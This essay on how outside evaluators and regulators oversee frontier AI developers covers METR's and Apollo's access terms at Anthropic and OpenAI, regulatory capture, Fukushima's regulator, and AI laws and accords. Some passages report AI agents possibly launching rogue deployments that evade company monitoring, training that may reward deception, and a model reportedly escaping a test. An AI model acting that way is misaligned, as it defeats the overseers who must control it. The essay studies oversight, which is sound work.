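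### METR's report on four companies

METR once had only informal arrangements for testing models before release, as *Clarifying METR's auditing role* pointed out. In February 2026 it began a more ambitious exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, describes the procedure:

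1. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought, which are the reasoning a model writes out as it works.
2. Each company supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
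5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication, as notice and not for approval.

METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

At the top of the report, METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the text noted it. Readers learn more from this than from blacked-out text, but they have to trust METR's judgement of what was important. METR concedes that this judgement was subjective and that some interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without a note.

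The companies could also leave at any point before approving the release of their information, and METR would not tell anyone. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out. METR offered this option partly because it depends on good relations with developers. For the same reason, it was slow to challenge redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. These admissions are credible because they reflect poorly on METR. They also suggest that readers should take its criticisms of the companies as a minimum.

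### What METR's reviews changed at Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the reviewers both redacted and unredacted drafts, so they could see what would be withheld from the public.

METR's review of the February 2026 report is more revealing. In that report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. It relied partly on a survey about how its staff used Opus 4.6. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". Its argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it.

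METR wrote that, on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" conclusion. It agreed because of evidence from other sources, including its own tests of the model. Someone who saw only that METR agreed would have missed most of this.

METR then published an updated review covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. An appendix explains how the two reviews differ. METR recommends that readers use the original review because it assesses what Anthropic first submitted. The outside review changed the argument and the presentation of the evidence, but not the rating. An audit looks better once the company has fixed what the auditor found, and METR avoided this problem by publishing both versions.

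METR partly disagreed with Anthropic in its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had given METR a private version of its August report and extensive other data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and METR says its review describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

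The disagreement is fairly good evidence that METR can publish conclusions Anthropic doesn't welcome. It doesn't verify the "low" rating for misalignment discussed at the start, because METR reviewed a different section of the report. METR's September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 had a similar limit. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR did that work unpaid, looked at whether the model could accelerate AI research, and expressly did not assess its alignment. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

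### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". The team has six people, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

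Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories the two sides agreed on in advance, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted content.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of outside evaluators, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier would receive less information than METR but could publish on similar terms. Those in the lowest do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights afterwards. Under its current terms, a favourable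 review from SecureBio deserves less weight than one from METR, even if SecureBio is just as competent and honest.

The consultancy Accenture is the third evaluator. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead work on testing models, their alignment and their safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

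### OpenAI's four agreements

In September, OpenAI said it wanted outside assessors to check whether the evidence in its safety cases holds up, whether its staff had followed the conditions, and whether training rewards deception (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

METR and Redwood each embedded one researcher at OpenAI in a trial between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers worked under escort, on devices that never left the building, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. According to the Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report on weaknesses in its monitoring, while the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and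 the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can receive source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints (versions saved during training), depending on what each assessment needs.

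Apollo is examining the four claims about subversion described earlier. UA.News reported that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Under the publication terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable".

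This rule will be hard to enforce, since unfavourable findings often depend on confidential evidence and OpenAI could usually cite a permitted reason for redacting them. Apollo Research is better protected by its right to explain publicly what it couldn't assess and how redactions affected its conclusions. It calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the agreement.

Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose OpenAI's refusal to attest. This rule has some merit, because employees can be mistaken and it is easier to hold a company to a formal statement. But some of what employees know is very hard to establish any other way. An evaluator at Boeing under these terms might have heard about undue pressure on the authorised representatives.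 She could have published it only if Boeing confirmed it or she found evidence like the internal survey of 2016.

OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR. An employee might therefore be unable to raise a complaint in confidence, and after October's dismissals at OpenAI, that could easily deter people from speaking up.

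Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It may examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but it can't publish results about such models, which removes much of the public benefit of embedding an evaluator. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people other than OpenAI's managers will see them.

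| Term | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, with some exclusions | More limited than METR's | Selected models, checkpoints, code and training records | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
| Duration | Began by mid-October 2026 | Investment planned over five years | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
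| Staff | Six | Led by Faculty | Six; OpenAI chooses their contacts | OpenAI approves each person |
| Funding | Anthropic discussed pilots in which non-profits use their own funds | Anthropic pays directly | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Other ties | Reviews of risk reports and other projects | Joint business group | Earlier joint research | Fuller assessment intended for 2027 |
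| Control of scope | Anthropic excludes certain categories of information | The partners agreed on the areas of work | Agreed claims, models and periods | OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Redaction and publication | No veto; METR can contest redactions in public | More limited rights than METR's | OpenAI can request redactions; Apollo can explain their effect | As for Apollo, but no results on internal-only models |

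OpenAI's plans with METR are broader in one respect. METR would study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and set its own priorities within that run. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed, as Mother Jones pointed out.

Goodfire will use its tools for analysing the inside of models to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but a contractor that helps debug a product is not well placed to tell the public whether it is safe.

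### Altman's pledge and what OpenAI signed

On 12 September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's November agreements do not meet that pledge. The clearest evidence is Transluce's statement that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". The statement goes against Transluce's own interest, since evaluators have an incentive to make their access sound impressive.

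Critics found other gaps. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, who had noticed that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages, also told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. That matters, she said, because employees "tell you what you're missing". Mother Jones argued that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what the assessors investigate, or let it set different terms for each of them. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

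OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, which asks for much less than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, and took this as a sign that the company was retreating from it. Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Altman's broader restatement of the promise of 20% of computing power is a precedent for such a retreat.

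OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations. It calls these agreements a first phase and expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to more employees, and Transluce intends to return in early 2027 with broader access, though the details are not final. OpenAI could therefore still keep its pledge of employee-like access, though late. Until someone has that access, outsiders should not give OpenAI credit for it, and they should judge the assessors' reports by the terms the assessors signed.

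The agreements still improve on the 2025 contracts. OpenAI was under political pressure to do something, but no law required it to let Apollo say publicly what Apollo could not see. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is clearly stronger, but comparing it with Transluce's exaggerates the gap between the companies, because SecureBio also works at Anthropic on narrow terms.

### Evaluators with other business at stake

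According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture would not meet that standard as an evaluator of Anthropic, because the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 and run a joint business group.

Anthropic's own, narrower criteria call for evaluators that hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that fees from Anthropic are unlikely to make it dependent. But it might still hesitate to publish something that hurt sales of a product the two companies promote together, a position similar to Arthur Andersen's with Enron.

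The letter's signatories may have had an interest too, because their rule would exclude large consultancies that compete with them for influence and staff. Independent assessors number only in the hundreds, and Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture could use that money to train many competent testers, who would be useful to Anthropic whether or not the public can rely on their verdicts. On a disputed safety question, a reader should prefer an evaluator that has no joint business with the developer.

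It is less clear who would pay for that evaluator. In Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a republished CNBC article, the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian said evaluators need a viable business model. Non-profits that refuse developers' money stay financially independent of them but can afford fewer staff, and six weeks of unpaid work is a short time to understand a company's tests.

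A possible sale can also create a business tie between an assessor and an AI developer. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an assessor that might receive another offer has a reason to stay on good terms with potential buyers.

### What the companies fear

The companies have real reasons for secrecy. Anthropic wrote that some of its information could help malicious actors, and that details of training and computing power are commercially sensitive. It withholds details of model architecture partly because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it says it tries to share them when they are essential to an assessment. METR's embedded team can't share its work even with METR colleagues who work on other projects with Anthropic.

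Evaluators can also be a security risk. In August METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models. This was much less serious than losing a developer's secrets, but a small non-profit that holds information from several developers would be an attractive target. Keeping devices on the premises, as OpenAI did in the summer, reduces this risk without limiting what evaluators see.

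Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that both developers and evaluators need privacy for outside evaluation to work. If a developer can see an evaluator's private test questions, it can train its model on them, which makes the test useless.

Apollo Research suggests that a third party can examine sensitive records and publish only its verdict. But a trade secret may also be the fact that matters most for judging a risk, one person familiar with the companies' negotiations told Reuters. For example, a training method might explain both why a model performs well and why it cheats. An evaluator's independence matters most when the evidence is secret, because the public then has to take the evaluator's word for the verdict.

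Security is a good reason to control devices, withhold some technical details and screen evaluators for conflicts of interest. It is a much weaker reason to restrict which employees may speak to evaluators, since those employees already know the secrets and the evaluators have signed confidentiality agreements. It also can't justify hiding that something was redacted.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with bank examiners, whom regulators place inside large banks because a bank understands its own risks better than any outsider. Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect, and Clubic questions how independent the evaluators are. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and voluntarily agreed the terms with them, whereas a bank can't choose its examiners, negotiate what they may see, or end the arrangement when their findings become inconvenient.

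## When trust in an AI oversight body is warranted

Several governments have created or proposed bodies to oversee AI developers, and a few of these have a legal right to information, as bank examiners do. If such a body looked at Anthropic's evidence and agreed that the risk from misalignment was "low", a reader who doubted the company would still have to decide whether to believe the government. The body's agreement should reassure that reader only if the body would have noticed a mistake and told the public about it.

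### Five conditions

An oversight body deserves trust to the extent that it meets five conditions. People can find evidence about each without seeing a developer's records.

1. It is independent, so its staff can disappoint the industry without risking their budget or careers. The evidence includes who appoints and can dismiss its leaders, who pays for it, where its staff worked before and go next, and whether it also has the job of promoting the industry.
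2. It is technically competent. It employs people who can run their own tests, and it sometimes finds problems that the developer missed.
3. It has legal power to demand documents, test models, stop a release, or impose a penalty that a very rich company would notice.
4. It is open about its findings. It publishes them, names the companies concerned and explains what it could not see.
5. It has acted against the industry's wishes, for example by refusing an approval or publishing a finding that a company tried to prevent.

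A well-drafted statute can supply much of the first four, but not a track record. A body that served the industry would seldom refuse a company something when the refusal would cost it a lot of money, so one such refusal is better evidence than a mission statement. The refusal has to concern safety, because officials can also punish a company for bad reasons, such as a political quarrel. The lack of a record is harder to interpret, because the body may be new or the companies may have behaved well.

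O'Neill's question "To do what?" applies here too. If an oversight body has no legal power, people can reasonably trust it to report a test result honestly, but not to keep a dangerous model off the market, however skilled its staff are.

### What counts as regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it regulates. The best-known explanation is in the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argues that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule that raises prices slightly costs each customer so little that few bother to learn about it, but it may be worth millions to a handful of firms. Those firms offer politicians votes and money in return for subsidies, barriers against new competitors, limits on rival products or fixed prices. Stigler tested the idea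 on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where many farmers used them and where railways had less to lose from the competition.

His theory makes capture easy to allege, since nearly every rule benefits some company. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets a higher standard of proof. Someone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this and did something that could plausibly have caused it. By this standard, OpenAI's support for a rule doesn't show that anyone captured the legislators who wrote it.

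Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a different agency, from weak capture, where regulation still helps but less than it should. They point out that industries often want weaker rules, whereas Stigler mostly had in mind rules that keep competitors out, and large AI developers could plausibly want either.

### Japan's nuclear regulator

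On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up an independent commission that interviewed more than 1,100 people. In its 2012 report the commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

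The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The commission found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the site could cut off all its power. NISA knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this, but gave it no specific instructions. In 1993 a second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had considered whether plants needed to prepare for a long power failure. It asked the operators to write the explanation of why this was unnecessary. TEPCO fought new rules through the industry's federation because the rules could interrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits.

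The parliamentary commission called the regulators' independence "a mockery" and found that they lacked expertise and transparency. The regulators had legal power, but they often left operators to apply the rules voluntarily. This evidence comes close to what Carpenter and Moss ask for, since it covers the public interest, the direction of policy and the industry's efforts to influence it. The commission's chairman complicated the conclusion a little by tracing the disaster, in his foreword to the English edition, to Japanese habits such as reflexive obedience. If those habits were the main cause, TEPCO's lobbying mattered less.

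In September 2012 Japan replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The government moved regulation out of the industry ministry, required the Diet to approve the authority's five commissioners, and restricted staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. The authority began broadcasting its meetings and required existing plants to meet new standards before restarting.

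The authority's record since then shows that a regulator can improve a great deal after a reform and still need watching ten years later. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and only 14 had restarted by the end of 2024. In 2021 the authority barred TEPCO from running another plant because of security failures, and in 2024 it rejected a reactor at Tsuruga because there might be an active fault beneath it. But many of its first staff came from NISA, and in 2022 some of its officials held undisclosed talks with the industry ministry about letting reactors run for longer than 60 years. One of the five commissioners voted against the resulting change.

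### How AI companies influence policy

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues looked for similar pressures by interviewing 17 experts on AI policy about how companies influence it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or steering what policymakers discuss, and 13 mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying. Ten mentioned the industry's influence over academic research, and nine mentioned its control over the information that reaches officials. Seven thought companies' prestige made officials more inclined to agree with the companies, and seven mentioned influence over the media. The experts worried mostly about missing or weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals at the expense of others.

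The counts show which channels the experts noticed but don't measure how much any channel changed a law, and 17 interviews are too few to rank the channels with confidence. The study is still useful for judging an oversight body because lobbying registers and donation records capture only part of this influence. For example, an official who has to ask developers to explain their technology may adopt the developers' view of it without meeting a lobbyist.

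AI developers' visible political spending has grown quickly. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, about $1.8 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic also spent about $3 million in 2025, and Meta, which lobbies on many other subjects, spent more than $26 million. The sums raised for campaigns are larger. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had raised about $125 million by the end of 2025. It announced that its first target would be Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a law on frontier AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

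That law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, shows how hard capture is to prove. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating amendments that removed that ban, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and brought the text closer to California's SB 53. Policy moved towards what the industry wanted. But Hochul could argue that matching rules in two large states also served the public, and the amendments also created a new oversight office. Someone who alleges capture would need to show that the companies' pressure caused the weaker terms and that consistency between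 states did not justify them.

### How the existing bodies and laws compare

The table applies the five conditions as of early December 2026 and separates the powers each body formally has from those it has used.

| Body or law | Independence | Technical competence | Power on paper | Openness | Power used, and record against the industry's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission, which also promotes European AI | Own specialists and an outside scientific panel | Can demand information and test models; the Commission can restrict and fine | Announces its requests; still reviewing the answers | Requests for information; no announced breach or fine |
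| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a ministry that also courts AI investment | Strong; more than 100 technical staff | None over developers | Publishes much of its research and some test results | Reports weaknesses but can't stop a release |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Part of the Commerce Department, with a role as the industry's contact | Runs its own tests | None over developers | Has published detailed criticism of Chinese models | No power to use against a developer |
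| California, SB 53 | Elected attorney general enforces it | State emergency office receives reports; not an AI specialist | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Annual anonymised summaries of incidents from 2027 | In force only since January 2026 |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Depends on who chooses and pays private verifiers and auditors | Would draw on private experts | Concern independent verification and the registration of AI auditors | Depends on what verifiers and auditors must publish | No record yet |
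| Illinois, SB 315 | State enforcement; untested | Untested | Frontier safety rules of the same family as SB 53 | Untested | No record yet |
| New York, RAISE Act | New office inside the state's financial regulator | Has to recruit AI specialists | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | The office has to report each year | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that since 2 December the office has also shared responsibility for enforcing a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of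 people without their consent, with fines of up to 7% of turnover.

So far the office has used only the mildest of its powers against frontier developers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that the office had found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures about their agents' attacks insufficient. On 6 November it sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

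Virkkunen, the head of enforcement, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but admitted that her officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The effectiveness of a legal duty to report therefore depends on how well companies monitor their agents.

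The office may not have power over these incidents. The EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that specialists therefore doubt that it applies. A Commission official replied that the Commission will not apply the rules to testing itself, but that they do apply when a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, as he said happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* expects this broad reading to lead to legal clashes. It also prematurely calls the Commission's requests an investigation. *EU will offenbar formelle Untersuchungen gegen OpenAI und Anthropic einleiten*, a summary of a Bloomberg report, says the Commission plans formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps not before January, but that the Commission's spokesman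 said it had only sent requests and was reviewing the answers.

The office can draw on independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its own independence is less clear because it must both promote and regulate AI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) recounts that the office reported on its enforcement and innovation work together when the Act's Advisory Forum met in November. Combining these two roles contributed to NISA's failure in Japan, though the Commission has not so far shown NISA's reluctance to ask questions.

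The British and American institutes have a different weakness, which is their closeness to the industry. The UK AI Security Institute probably has the strongest technical staff of any government body in the table, but it isn't a regulator and relies on developers' cooperation. Its parent ministry has also signed partnership agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to promote the use of AI in Britain. The American centre was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed it and described it as the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. That role is useful, but it is an awkward one for an oversight body.

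In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system for federal scrutiny of frontier models before their release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In August officials met the largest developers to clear up confusion about the rules, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the resulting rulebook is private and that smaller developers are unhappy. There may be good security reasons to keep parts of it secret, but outsiders can't judge a review without knowing its rules. Rules that established companies know better than newcomers also resemble the barriers Stigler described.

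The American states have more legal power than either institute but less expertise. New York has placed its office in the Department of Financial Services, which has a long record of penalising banks, including a $340 million settlement with Standard Chartered in 2012. That record suggests the department is willing to confront an industry, but it doesn't show that the department understands AI. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies certify developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. If developers can choose their certifier, they have the same reason to look for a lenient one as Gujarat's factories had.

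### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. The one-page document sets out four layers of oversight for each company:

- internal controls on its models in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, including controls to stop models hacking into other systems
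- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems

The Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", states no penalties. National Law Review notes that it also puts no federal agency in charge, doesn't define what makes an auditor independent, and doesn't require anyone to publish the audits.

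The administration's main argument is that the companies understand the technology and the government should not slow them down. Trump told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, and that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misused them. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technical progress had made earlier legislative proposals obsolete (both reported by Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Zuckerberg called the Accord a start, and its text states that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. National Law Review makes a better version of the argument, that a duty to have effective controls and independent tests may stay relevant longer than detailed technical rules.

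Complexity doesn't by itself favour self-policing. Nuclear reactors are also complex, and Japan responded with a more expert regulator. National Law Review's argument is sound, but it supports a flexible law at least as well as it supports a voluntary promise.

Critics mostly object that nothing happens to a company that ignores the Accord. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist, doubted that anyone should put "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster" (Common Dreams, *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'*, 2026). Wheeler objects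 that the companies can still decide how much oversight they get (*Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, 2026).

A former official of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, made the most precise criticism of the Accord in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The law requires CFIUS's agreements with companies to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The Accord's signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and the official says government lawyers would strike out both words because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. This is slightly too harsh, because the signatories also say their companies "are committed to doing this" in a later sentence, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point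 AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

The signatures on the Accord shouldn't by themselves give people more confidence in the technology, because a company with poor controls could sign just as easily. Zuckerberg said the Accord should increase confidence, but what the companies do next is better evidence, and they now have dates to meet. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they would introduce their controls, all by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance (CNA, 2026).

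Outsiders can check whether a company has named an auditor by 31 December, so this promise is more useful than the original text. The 2023 commitments to the White House had no such follow-up. But the auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably audit against, and the companies' own "internal" standards may not be demanding. OpenAI and Anthropic already work with outside evaluators, so they could meet the first deadline without doing anything new. An appointment at Meta, Nvidia or xAI would be more informative, especially if the company published the auditor's terms and the auditor were free to criticise it.

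### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would make much of this compulsory. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties (Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)). It has not become law, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

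Under the bill described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, large developers would have to undergo a yearly independent audit and publish a redacted report of it. The very largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI over three years, would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by a new Commerce Department official. The verifier could see unredacted material at any time. If it judged that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A company that broke such an order could face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day.

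On paper, this would give the federal government more power over AI developers than any body in the table has, except perhaps the EU's. Congress's auditors would also report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the industry. But each developer would hire its own verifier, although the government would license it. The Secretary would also be the only federal official who could restrict a model over an imminent catastrophe, by issuing an emergency order, so one reluctant politician could prevent federal action.

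The July version would also stop states from imposing new duties on catastrophic risk, audits or incident reports, a provision aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office defends a uniform national standard as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. But if a captured federal office replaced several state ones, nobody else could easily make up for its failures. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has been rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, which improves her chances, but Trump opposes federal legislation and could veto a bill.

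### Can a body criticise companies it depends on?

A government institute that tests models by invitation needs good relations with developers, just as METR does, and developers may never invite it. In April 2024, five months after developers promised at a British summit to let governments test their models, Politico reported that most leading companies had not yet given the UK institute pre-release access.

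An oversight body's fear of losing access to models can make its silence weaker evidence of safety without making its criticisms less credible. Suppose, with invented figures, that a body with guaranteed access publicly criticises 80% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A second body, which fears losing its access, publishes half as many criticisms of each. A criticism from either body is eight times as likely when the model is unsafe as when it is safe, so both bodies' criticisms deserve equal weight. But a reader who starts out 60% confident that a model is safe should become about 87% confident if the first body stays silent, and only about 70% confident if the second does.

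The American centre's publications fit this pattern. In September 2025 it published a harsh evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reported that agents built on one of them were on average 12 times as likely as American models to follow malicious instructions. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so the centre did not need the company's permission to test them. But access may not explain the harshness, since the American government also had political reasons to criticise a Chinese rival.

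Some legislators want to end overseers' dependence on the developers they oversee. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, who could chair the Senate's commerce committee in the new Congress, proposed requiring developers to give qualified testers and auditors the access they need to assess risks and investigate serious incidents (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). A compulsory fee like the one that funds the PCAOB could let companies pay for oversight without choosing the overseer.

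Guaranteed access would help most where an oversight body's staff already want to find problems and know where to look. The FAA had power over Boeing, but it relied on Boeing's own employees to tell it what mattered. NISA had known about the danger from a tsunami for years, so it did not need TEPCO's goodwill to learn about it, but it still gave no order.

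## What the public believes and how it can judge without expertise

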